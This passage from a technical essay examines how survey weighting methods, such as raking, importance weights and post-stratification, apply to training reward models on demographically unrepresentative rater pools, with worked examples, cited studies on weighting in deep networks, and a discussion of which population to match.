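where $q(x)$ is the share of such people who prefer the detailed response on medical prompts. Let $q$ be 0.8 for younger and 0.4 for older people, with or without a degree. Let 30% of the prompts from older people without a degree be medical, and 10% of everyone else's. At $\sigma(\delta)=0.4$, the contributions are 0.04 for both younger groups and 0 for both older groups. That is a pure age effect, so weights that match the age and education margins balance it exactly. At $\sigma(\delta)=0.5$, they are 0.03 for both younger groups, −0.01 for older graduates and −0.03 for older people without a degree, and no sum of an age effect and a degree effect gives those four numbers.

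Linearity matters only at the parameters that the whole population would produce, but the developer doesn't know those in advance. In this example the error is small. If age and education are unrelated in the population, the correct medical share is 0.525, and the raked weights computed earlier for the 100 raters give 0.520. But a network has many parameters, and we can't expect a few matched totals to balance the gradients for all of them. Kimura and Hino (2024) likewise note in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that matching finitely many averages doesn't necessarily recover the true importance weights, even with unlimited data.

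The other way to get a correct average also works here. If the probability of taking part is log-linear in the traits, raking a large pool gets every gradient right on average, even if the gradient is not linear in those traits.

### Shifts in prompts and shifts in raters

Whether training needs weights depends on what differs between the data and the intended use. Ignoring age, suppose that 80% of people prefer the detailed response on factual questions and 40% prefer it on programming questions. Factual questions make up 70% of the training data but half of the questions users ask. A network that can tell the two kinds apart fits a gap of 1.386 on factual questions and −0.405 on programming questions whatever the mix, so weights would not change the fit.

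A cruder model gives detail the same bonus on every prompt. Trained without weights, it predicts that the more detailed answer is preferred with probability 0.68, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.754. When programming questions are weighted up to half of the total, the probability falls to 0.60 and the gap to 0.405. This bonus is still wrong for both kinds of question, but it is the best single bonus for the mix of questions users ask.

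Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved the general result. A model is correctly specified if some parameters $\theta^*$ give the true choice probability for every pair. At those parameters the expected prediction error is zero for each pair, so the expected gradient is zero under any weights that depend only on the pair. Weighted and unweighted training therefore have the same target parameters, and equal weights are optimal in large samples. If the model is misspecified, the expected errors cancel only across pairs, and how they cancel depends on the weights. In large samples the best weight is then the pair's importance weight. Survey statisticians call the resulting method pseudo-maximum likelihood.

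For moderate samples, Shimodaira's answer lies between no weighting and full weighting. One compromise raises each importance weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the age weights give a share of 0.64 and an effective sample size of 96, compared with 0.60 and 84 for the full weights. Kimura and Hino also describe a version that divides by a mixture of the two distributions, which limits how large any weight can get.

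Shimodaira compared equal weights only with other weights, and only in large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the comparison to every possible method and to finite samples. For a correctly specified model, the extra loss on the target data from unweighted training is at most of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

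up to a logarithmic factor. Here $I_S$ measures how precisely the training data determine each parameter, and $I_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter costs on the target data. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. If programming questions are rare in training, the parameters that matter for them are imprecise, and no weighting scheme can supply the missing information.

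Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer, while weighted training converges to the right one. Their bound for weighted training requires a limit on the largest importance weight, and they prove the bound optimal only for specially constructed cases. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023) found in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that flexible models with no fixed number of parameters also need weights if they cannot represent the true function.

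How far this applies to a real reward model is uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and logistic regression is one of the examples Ge and colleagues work out. But their guarantee for it holds only when the number of observations exceeds roughly the fourth power of the number of parameters, which is about a trillion pairs for a thousand parameters. They say this threshold may be loose. The guarantee also assumes a single best fit.

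Now let the 80% and the 40% belong to younger and older people again. The numbers are the same, but no network can do what the better one did with the two kinds of question, because its input contains nothing about the rater. What it learns for a pair $z$ is an average over whoever judged that pair:

$$P(y=1\mid z) = \sum_a P(a\mid z)\,P(y=1\mid z,a),$$

where $a$ is the rater's age group. If the age mix in the pool differs from the mix in the population, the left-hand side differs as well. A perfectly specified network with unlimited data would converge to 0.68 and a gap of 0.754, and it takes weights to bring the gap down to 0.405. (Whether one average share is the right basis for scoring responses in a divided population is a separate matter.)

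The weights can depend on age even though the network doesn't take age as an input. Kimura and Hino give the relevant theorem, which is due to Zadrozny. If selection depends only on certain recorded variables, weighting each example by one over its selection probability makes the expected training loss equal the expected loss in the target population. The proof doesn't require the model to receive all of those variables.

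This distinction settles much of the argument about weighting. Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are expressive enough to be close to correctly specified. That is a serious reason to doubt that weights help when the prompts change, or when a policy in training starts to produce new kinds of responses, but it doesn't apply when the mix of raters is wrong. Even if the network took the rater's age as an input, the developer would still need population shares to combine the age groups' predicted preferences into one score.

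### The right mix on every prompt

A survey estimate requires only one average to be right, but a reward model has to predict $P(a\mid z)$ correctly for each prompt, and one weight per rater can't guarantee that.

Suppose 500 raters, 350 younger and 150 older, each judge one pair. Of these pairs, 100 have medical prompts and are judged by 90 younger and 10 older raters. The other 400 pairs go to 260 younger and 140 older raters. The age groups have the same preferences as before on every prompt, and each comparison carries its rater's usual weight, 0.714 for younger raters and 1.667 for older raters.

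| Prompts | Older raters | Raw share | Weighted share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| All others | 35% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Together | 30% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The overall average is exactly right, which would be enough for a survey office, but the reward model is wrong on both kinds of prompt. A network that fits the medical share gives the detailed response a lead of 0.93, more than twice the 0.405 that the population's preferences imply. On other prompts, the weights overcorrect. A real network shares parameters between prompts, so its medical scores would probably fall between the two rows, but the developer cannot know where.

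For the gradient, the missing auxiliary variable is the product of age and prompt type. Matching it requires a weight of 50/90 = 0.56 for younger medical raters and 50/10 = 5 for older ones. These weights restore the 0.60 but reduce the effective sample size to 36 out of 100.

Adding more traits and finer topics soon leaves too few raters for each combination. Sana and colleagues match seven traits, using data with 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters, which is large for a public dataset with demographic records. If each trait had only three categories, there would be 2,187 combinations, more than the number of raters, and splitting the prompts into 20 topics would make 43,740 cells. Matching each trait's margins separately within each topic would still impose about 300 constraints. Sana and colleagues match only the overall margins.

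Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, show how quickly the guarantees weaken as cells get small. They assume that the developer knows each group's share of the target population and that the training data within each group are typical of it. The weights are then post-stratification weights, and the bound on the extra loss contains the term

$$\frac{4L}{\varepsilon^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4K/\delta)}{2n}},$$

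where $K$ is the number of groups, $L$ is the largest possible loss, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and every group's share of the training data exceeds $\varepsilon$. With two groups, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, this term falls to 0.1 at about 500,000 comparisons if the smaller group makes up 30% of the data. If it makes up 10%, the figure is about 40 million. These are worst-case bounds, and real training would need far fewer comparisons, but halving the smallest group multiplies the requirement by 16.

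The better remedy is to assign prompts to raters at random. The age mix is then the same on every prompt apart from chance, and a single weight per rater is enough. This doesn't work when raters write their own prompts, as they did in the data that Sana and colleagues used. In that case, a developer could pool information across sparse cells with a hierarchical model of group preferences, like the one Petrova and colleagues used to rank finished language models. For a reward model, though, the group adjustments would have to vary with the prompt.

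Another approach chooses weights by their effect on the network and ignores raters' traits. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does this to remove biases such as a reliance on surface cues. It starts from a trained reward model and estimates how extra weight on each training pair would change the expected loss on each part of a benchmark. It then uses these estimates to calculate the weights that would produce a desired change in those losses, and retrains. The procedure resembles calibration, with estimated effects on the loss in place of auxiliary variables. But its target is a change in benchmark performance, so the weights make the model more representative of a population only if the benchmark itself is representative.

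### Guarantees for weighted learning

Some theory carries over from estimating an average to training a model. The main new difficulty is that training compares a vast number of candidate models and keeps the one with the lowest weighted loss. The weighted loss must therefore be close to the population loss for all the candidates at once. If it is much too low for only a few bad candidates, training may still select one of them.

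Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2016), in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, proved such a result for classifiers, which predict a yes-or-no label $Y$ from inputs $X$. They weight each error by one over the inclusion probability, as Horvitz and Thompson did for totals:

$$\bar L(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X_i)\neq Y_i\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when classifier $g$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. The theorem assumes known inclusion probabilities and a sampling scheme that draws each unit independently but starts over until the sample has exactly $n$ members. Under this scheme, selecting some units makes selecting others less likely, so the fluctuations partly offset one another and a standard bound for independent data still holds. The theorem also assumes that the class of candidate classifiers has a finite VC dimension $V$, which is the largest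 number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

The chosen classifier's error rate then exceeds the best possible one by an amount whose sampling part has the leading term

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\,\big[\log(4/\delta)+V\log(N+1)\big]}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n/N}{\min_i \pi_i}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is the largest design weight divided by $N/n$, the weight everyone would have under equal-probability sampling. In the earlier design that drew 70 younger and 30 older users from 10,000, it is 0.01/0.006 = 1.67, so the bound is as wide as it would be for 60 equally weighted raters. Kish's formula gave 84 because it depends on the spread of all the weights, while this bound must hold even for a candidate whose errors all fall on the most heavily weighted people.

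Clémençon and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two classes, one much noisier than the other. They drew 1,100 training points from 20,000, giving points in the noisy class ten times the inclusion probability of the others. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, misclassified 18% of new cases when trained on this sample without weights and 2% when trained with them. It misclassified 4% when trained on a simple random sample of the same size, so the deliberately unbalanced sample gave better results than the random one when correctly weighted. For decision trees, the error rates were 11% without weights, 6% with weights and 8% with the simple random sample.

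They note that the extension to smooth losses, including the logistic loss, is straightforward. The obstacles for reward models are the other assumptions. Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities of volunteer raters. The bound is also useless for large networks, whose VC dimension $V$ is far greater than the number of preference pairs. With 100 raters, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, even for a class with $V = 10$.

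Medical statistics has a closer parallel for self-selected samples. Researchers often learn a treatment rule, which assigns treatments according to patients' traits, from a clinical trial whose participants differ from the patients who will be treated. Zhao, Josse and Yang (2023), in *Efficient and robust transfer learning of optimal individualized treatment regimes*, reweight the trial participants with entropy calibration, which yields raking weights. They take the totals from a second sample with known design weights, much as Wu does for volunteers.

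They assume overlap and a weaker form of ignorable selection, which concerns only the average outcome under each treatment. They also assume that treatment assignment and loss to follow-up depend only on recorded variables. They estimate a rule's value, which is the average outcome if everyone followed the rule. The estimate is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the true value if the survival model is correct, or if the models of trial participation, treatment and follow-up are all correct.

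In simulations with about 3,000 trial participants and every model correct, the calibrated method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 7% for a method that ignored the difference in populations. When every model was wrong, the calibrated method's intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

Learning the rule is harder than estimating its value. The error in the value shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, but the error in the rule's coefficients shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving the coefficient error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Zhao and colleagues also prove a counterpart to Shimodaira's result. If the class of rules under consideration contains the best possible rule, a method that ignores the population shift still finds it but gives a biased estimate of its value.

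That last result shouldn't reassure a developer with the wrong mix of raters. A treatment rule takes the patient's traits as input, so a shift in those traits is like a shift in prompts. But a reward model doesn't take the rater's traits as input, so training without weights leads to the wrong scores as well as a wrong estimate of how good they are. The treatment rules in the paper are also linear, with only a few coefficients.

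### Standard errors when one rater judges many pairs

For a small model, survey statistics also provides a standard error for weighted training. The residuals of the answers give way to $e_k$, the unexplained part of each rater's contribution to the gradient:

$$V(\hat\theta) \approx H^{-1}\Big(\sum_k w_k^2\, e_k e_k^\top\Big)H^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. For the single pair judged by 100 raters, the standard error of the gap is 0.21. The fitted 0.405 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.82, even if selection is ignorable given age.

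The sum runs over raters, not comparisons, because one rater's errors are correlated. The 1,394 raters in the data that Sana and colleagues use supplied about 41 pairs each. If that correlation is 0.05, the figure used earlier, the variance is about three times what it would be for independent pairs, so the 57,750 pairs give about as much precision as 19,000 independent ones. The true correlation may well be higher, because raters scored several responses at each turn of a conversation and Sana and colleagues turned the scores into pairs. Four scored responses can produce six pairs, all derived from the same four scores.

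Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Survey-aware Machine Learning* that clustered data also distort model testing. If one rater's comparisons appear in both the training and test data, a network may score well on the test by learning that rater's quirks, so the developer should keep each rater's comparisons together when splitting the data. PyTorch, which many researchers use to build networks, has no built-in support for survey designs. Oh and colleagues reviewed 16 methodological papers on machine learning with survey data, and the only one that included deep networks did not address design-based uncertainty.

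In their own example, they trained decision-tree models to predict diabetes from an American health survey that deliberately oversamples older adults. On the weighted population, the model trained with survey weights ranked a person with diabetes above one without it 83.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the model trained without weights. The intervals overlapped, so the gain may be due to chance.

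The variance formula does not hold for a large network. It requires a single best set of parameters and an invertible $H$. Ge and colleagues list much the same conditions among their theory's limits. Many settings of a network's parameters produce identical predictions, so $H$ has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and the result depends on the random starting point.

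Resampling avoids the formula. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis on 200 resampled datasets to get an interval for the value of their treatment rule. A developer could resample whole raters, recalibrate the weights and retrain each time, but 200 training runs are expensive for a large reward model, and the variation between runs would mix sampling error with the randomness of training. No accepted design-based method separates the two. It is much cheaper to keep the trained model fixed and measure how well it predicts the choices of newly recruited raters. That measurement is an average, so the usual survey formulas apply if the developer treats each rater as a cluster.

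## Weights in networks that can fit every label

Weighted training ends when the weighted prediction errors balance, so if a model cannot fit every recorded choice, the weights determine which errors it makes. A large network may be able to fit every choice. Its errors then all shrink toward zero, so they balance under any weights.

### How a score gap outgrows its weight

In a simplified picture of a network that memorizes, each preference pair has one label and its own adjustable score gap $\Delta$, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Training starts at $\Delta = 0$ and raises the gap at a rate equal to the weight times the prediction error, $w\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Solving for the gap after training time $t$ gives

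$$e^{\Delta} + \Delta = 1 + wt.$$

With the age weights for the pool of 100 raters, the network assigns these probabilities to the choices it has seen:

| Training time | A younger rater's choice (weight 0.714) | An older rater's choice (weight 1.667) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 0.863 | 0.937 |
| 100 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The heavier weight makes the gap for the older rater's pair larger than the gap for the other pair, by an amount that approaches log(1.667/0.714) = 0.85 points. Both gaps keep growing, so this difference becomes a smaller and smaller share of each.

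In a real network, pairs share parameters. In the simplest case, the score is a linear function of fixed features of the response, with coefficients $\theta$. The data are separable if some $\theta$ gives the chosen response the higher score in every pair. Doubling that $\theta$ doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so no $\theta$ minimizes the loss, and training keeps increasing its norm. A pair with weight $w$ and a large gap $\Delta$ has a loss of about $w e^{-\Delta}$, so the pairs with the smallest gaps soon account for nearly all of the loss.

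Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of $\theta$ then converges to the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given length of $\theta$. This direction depends on which pairs are in the data but not on their weights. Wang and colleagues explain that this is because a weight of 3 is equivalent to including a pair three times, and extra copies don't change the smallest gap.

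### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also have no effect in ordinary networks. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photos of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Across 17 versions, the relative weight of the two classes ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each version for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) from each of nine random starting points.

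Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. When each version's answer was the majority vote of its nine networks, an average of 82% of the 17 versions gave the same answer on a test image. Among networks that differed only in their random start, the average was 78%.

The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences had the same meaning. But with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weights still made a difference after three or four epochs, which is how long developers usually train BERT.

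Ignoring weights does little harm when every image has a right answer, but the right probability for a preference pair depends on who is in the population. Byrd and Lipton also ran a test closer to this situation, in which they flipped 5% of the labels in each class. The network fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights again had little effect. However, the flips were random, while older raters differ systematically from younger ones.

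Several changes to training gave different results:

- L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect. It stops the parameters from growing indefinitely, so some errors remain for the weights to balance.
- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not restore it. Dropout does not penalize large parameters.
- A residual network, a deeper design, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs if it used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Without batch normalization the effect vanished. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this.
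- Removing some of the images of one class clearly changed the predictions. Weighting the loss to compensate for the missing images did not change them back.

Regularization is an awkward fix for a survey statistician because it makes the size of the correction depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights, and nothing about the population determines the right penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller replication, also found that the effect of weighting faded on CIFAR-10.

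### What the weights change along the way

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained these results mathematically. For a linear model on separable data, they bounded the distance between the direction of the parameters after $t$ steps and the maximum-margin direction $\theta^*$:

$$\left|\frac{\theta_t}{\lVert\theta_t\rVert}-\theta^*\right| \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

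Here $n$ is the number of data points, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the smallest gap at the maximum-margin solution. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are from $p^*$, each point's share in determining that solution. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training approaches $\theta^*$ but not where it ends up. The approach is very slow because halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This is consistent with the long time BERT took to settle.

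For neural networks, Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result. As an L2 penalty shrinks toward zero, the best solution approaches the same maximum margin whatever the weights on the training examples. The proof assumes that the network eventually fits every label and has a particular structure without bias terms. Networks with equal margins can still make different predictions on new cases, so this result alone does not show that reweighting leaves all predictions unchanged.

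In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied early training in a small network, using 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed about 183 steps for the two rare ones. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. Weights can equalize these times but don't change the final fit.

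This early benefit may not carry over fully to raters. The rare digits look different from the common ones, so the network can learn them separately. A reward model receives no information about the rater, so it can learn older people's preferences separately only where their prompts or responses also differ from other people's.

### A loss function that keeps the weights

Wang and colleagues argued that the problem lies in the loss function. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the gap grows, and they replaced it with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/\Delta$ for large gaps. In the simplified picture with a separate gap for each pair, the gap then grows at the rate $w/\Delta^2$, so for long training

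$$\Delta \approx (3wt)^{1/3}.$$

The older rater's gap stays $(1.667/0.714)^{1/3} = 1.33$ times the younger rater's, however long training continues. Under the logistic loss, this ratio approaches 1.

For linear models, Wang and colleagues proved that the final direction depends on the weights. They also analyzed an artificial dataset in which one class had $\tau$ times as many examples as the other. With the new loss and suitable weights, the error on balanced test data can fall to zero as the dataset grows, while the maximum-margin solution misclassifies at least one case in eight. Suitable weights in this theorem are close to $\tau^3$, although a ratio of $\tau$ would balance the training loss.

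The experiments used networks trained until they fitted every training label. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was identifying hair color in photos of celebrities, with one group reduced to 33 images. Weights had little effect with the usual loss but improved accuracy with the new one. Accuracy with the weighted new loss was up to nine percentage points higher than with the weighted usual loss, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 improved it further.

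A developer who adopts this method loses part of what calibration provides. Cubing the age weights would change their ratio from 2.33 to 12.7, and the weighted pool would no longer match the population's age totals. The new loss also breaks the link between score gaps and choice probabilities, so a population share of 60% would generally no longer give a gap of 0.405. The method also requires a loss with a slowly falling tail. Squared error does not fall exponentially, yet the model that Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyzed with it reaches the same solution with or without weights, because the model can fit its targets exactly.

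### Several labels on one pair, or one

How much of this applies to preference data depends on how many raters judge each pair. The calculations below are based on reasoning about the loss function, not on experiments.

Suppose two younger raters choose response A and one older rater chooses response B on the same pair. The network has one score gap for the pair and cannot fit all three labels, so it settles on the weighted share for A. Without weights, that is 2/3, or 0.67. With weights of 0.714 and 1.667, it is

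$$\frac{2 \times 0.714}{2 \times 0.714 + 1.667} = 0.46.$$

The weights change the score gap from 0.69 in favor of A to 0.15 in favor of B, so B now gets the higher score. More training does not undo this, because the disagreement remains. Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear models, where the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that no parameters can separate.

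*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a related pattern in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the data contained opposite choices for the same pair, the loss terms for those choices partly offset each other. The gaps moved toward the majority's choices and stayed negative for the minority's.

Now suppose that each of 1,000 similar pairs, all with a detailed and a brief response, goes to a single rater from the original pool. About 680 of the labels favor the detailed response. A network that memorizes the labels pushes its predicted probability of each one toward 1, whatever the label's weight. If it then treats a new pair like the most similar one in its training data, it will favor the detailed response about 68% of the time, which is the unweighted share rather than the 60% that the developer's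 weights were meant to produce.

Real networks fall between these two cases. They may treat very similar pairs as nearly identical for a long time before memorizing the differences, and until then the weights still affect the compromise. But most public datasets with demographic records are single-label. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, and Community Alignment's raters started from a shared prompt only about 2% of the time.

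### One pass through the data

The usual reply is that developers stop training a reward model long before it can memorize its data. In a single pass, the network trains on each pair only once, and the pair's weight multiplies that one update. If the pairs are independent, the average update points in the direction that reduces the weighted loss over the whole source of data, not just the sample. The weights therefore have an effect, although one pass may end before the network's scores have fully adjusted to them.

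Training practice mostly supports this reply. *RewardBench 2* describes training for one epoch as standard, to avoid overfitting. Cohere's developers report in *Command A* (2025) that their reward models memorized heavily and that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. They trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones. But *RewardBench 2* also found that a second epoch can help. Eight of the 18 best models in its training experiments were trained for two epochs.

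*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on memorization. The researchers trained small reward models on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. Accuracy on held-out data was best after one epoch, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as expected if the network had memorized pairs from the previous pass. Five runs continued to ten epochs and showed the same pattern, which the researchers take as a sign that the network had memorized all the data. The number of parameters they trained was equal to only about 2% of the model's total, and this method usually produces less memorization than full training.

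Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization by comparing how well a network predicted a rater's choice with and without that rater's data in its training set. In Community Alignment, the difference was especially large for raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom came from a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people. A developer matching a population's education levels might well give such a group extra weight. But the memorization results suggest that the network learns many of these raters' choices individually and learns little that applies to similar new raters, so the extra weight might accomplish less than intended.

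Preference fine-tuning can also start to resemble the maximum-margin case within a few epochs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how much each of 1,000 pairs contributed to the updates during DPO. At the start, the top 10% of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total. After three epochs of training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the top 10% accounted for 44 to 52%. Training on a larger dataset would probably take longer to reach this point.

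When four scored responses become six pairs, one pass through the pairs trains the model on each response three times. OpenAI's researchers grouped InstructGPT's pairs by prompt because of this kind of repetition.

Other recent experiments confirm that weights can change reward models in practice. After the reweighting in *Patterning in Practice*, the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs in which the worse response was longer or more elaborately formatted. On pairs in which the better response was longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Demographic weights would probably have smaller effects because they do not target such a change.

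*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on decisions governed by rules, compared two ways of weighting the same training data for a reward model. The model ranked a response with a correct answer above one with an incorrect answer 87.1% of the time with one weighting and 91.9% with the other. For each version, the researchers used validation data to choose which training checkpoint to keep, a form of early stopping.

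*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest to testing how weighting interacts with training length. It compared methods after one and two epochs on data in which up to 30% of the labels had been flipped. Its own method gives less weight to labels that look wrong, regardless of who the rater is. Ordinary DPO was among the most accurate methods on held-out pairs but produced some of the least preferred responses, so held-out accuracy can be a poor guide to which methods produce preferred responses.

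None of these studies trained a reward model with fixed rater weights for different numbers of epochs and measured how much of the weights' effect remained. A developer could test this by training one model with age weights and one without, then comparing their scores after each epoch on pairs judged by a new, balanced group of raters.

### Ways to keep the weights effective

Early stopping is the easiest precaution. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on validation data, which improved results with both the usual loss and their own. For a reward model, the validation data should come from new raters, weighted to match the reference population. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so the weighted loss is a better criterion when the size of the score gap matters.

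Training fewer parameters also makes it harder to fit every label. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights when only the last layer of a network is retrained, and cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. A last layer with 4,096 inputs could not fit 57,750 arbitrary choices, so the weights would still influence which choices it fits best. But such a model may be too simple to learn what people prefer.

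Subsampling works even if the network memorizes all its training data, because the removed pairs are not in that data. To balance the pool of 100 by age, a developer would keep all 30 older raters and a random 30 of the 70 younger ones. If each rater is kept with a probability proportional to their weight, the share that remains is the average weight divided by the largest weight. Matching age leaves 60 raters, compared with an effective sample size of 84 for weighting. Matching education as well leaves about 45, compared with 75. The subset has to stay the same throughout training, since drawing a new one for each epoch would eventually expose the network to every pair. Wang and colleagues found that discarding data from the larger groups competed strongly with more elaborate methods.

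If several raters judge each pair, the developer can put the weights into the label. The pair with two younger raters and one older rater would become one example with a target probability of 0.46 for response A. Cohere's developers already train on targets between 0 and 1, using 0.5 for ties and 0.999 for their most reliable labels. A network that fits the 0.46 target perfectly has learned the weighted share, so memorizing the target preserves the correction. With only one label per pair, the developer would need a separate model to predict how each group would have judged the pair.

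## Which population to match and how its preferences combine

Weights that affect training help only if they match the right population. The running example used the system's users as the reference population and counted each user once. A developer could reasonably choose another population, which would change the weights.

### Adults, users and everyone affected

Suppose 35% of a country's adults are under 40, and 65% of these younger adults and 35% of older adults use the system. Half of the users are then under 40, as in the running example. If younger users each send three times as many prompts as older users, they account for three quarters of all prompts. The table shows what each choice means for the pool of 70 younger and 30 older raters, assuming preferences depend only on age.

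| Reference population | Under 40 | Weight, younger rater | Weight, older rater | Effective sample size | Share preferring detail | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, counted by prompts sent | 75% | 1.07 | 0.83 | 99 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Users, counted once each | 50% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| The country's adults | 35% | 0.50 | 2.17 | 63 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The reward for detail is five times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. Counting by prompts describes the service's typical exchange, but it gives heavy users most of the weight. Matching the country's adults makes sense for a public service, and Petrova and colleagues used census shares this way for their ranking. Eckman and colleagues also raised a fourth candidate, which is everyone the system affects. This includes people who never open it, such as a tenant whose landlord has a chatbot write the eviction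 letter, but nobody publishes totals for these people.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), for example, matches its sample to the population of AI assistant users. The survey covered 1,999 American adults, recruited through Prolific, who had used an AI assistant in the past month. No census counts such people, so Zou estimated how many there are in each combination of age and education. Zou took the number of adults in each combination from census microdata. Pew publishes the share of adults who use AI by age and by education separately, and Zou raked these shares to estimate the share for each combination.

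Zou argues that raking to the general adult population would add bias. AI adoption rises with education and falls with age, so population totals would make a sample of users look like a population that includes many non-users. In the survey, general-population weights lowered the share of users whose main assistant is ChatGPT from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's share from 25% to 31%, probably because Gemini's users are older. The effective sample size fell from about 1,800 to 620. Across four estimates, results weighted to the general population differed from those weighted to AI users by 3.6 percentage points on average, while unweighted results differed by only 0.6. Zou had no outside figures to check the shares against, so the claim of bias is based on how the target population is defined, not on a measured error.

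A developer who wants to represent all adults needs to include some raters who don't use AI. If every rater is a user, weighting the pool to match totals for all adults would make older users stand in for older non-users. A 70-year-old who talks to a chatbot every day may want different things from a 70-year-old who has never used one.

### Totals for people, prompts and responses

Totals for weighting can come from a census, which counts people, or from usage logs, which count prompts. Zou notes that platforms keep their usage data private, and that one platform's data would not show what people do on rival services anyway. Giving older people more weight also changes the mix of prompts if raters write their own, because in Zou's survey the share of users who code with AI falls by about four percentage points per decade of age.

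Responses have no equivalent of a population census. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible responses as effectively unbounded. No office could count how many of the possible answers to a prompt are detailed, or decide when two wordings amount to the same answer. A language model assigns a probability to each response, but those probabilities describe only that model at one time.

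Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, offer a substitute for the missing totals. Their method represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, so ten paraphrases of one answer together get about as much weight as a single version would. The loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. They proved that adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the scores learned this way but can substantially change those from ordinary training. However, the result depends on the space and distance measure the developer chooses, as Halpern and colleagues point out, whereas a census total doesn't depend on any such choice by the statistician.

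### One score for a divided population

Survey weights estimate quantities that exist whether or not anyone draws a sample, such as the 0.60 share of users who prefer the detailed response. But when users disagree, a single reward score for the population is undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining their preferences.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training combines the choices first and then converts the combined share to a score gap. With the right age weights, this gives log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. A developer could instead find the gap for each age group, 1.386 for younger people and −0.405 for older people, and average the two:

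$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.386) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.405) = 0.490$$

The results differ because the logistic function is curved. Raising a share from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 points to the gap, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.81. Both calculations use the correct population shares, so the developer can't decide which one to prefer by improving the weights.

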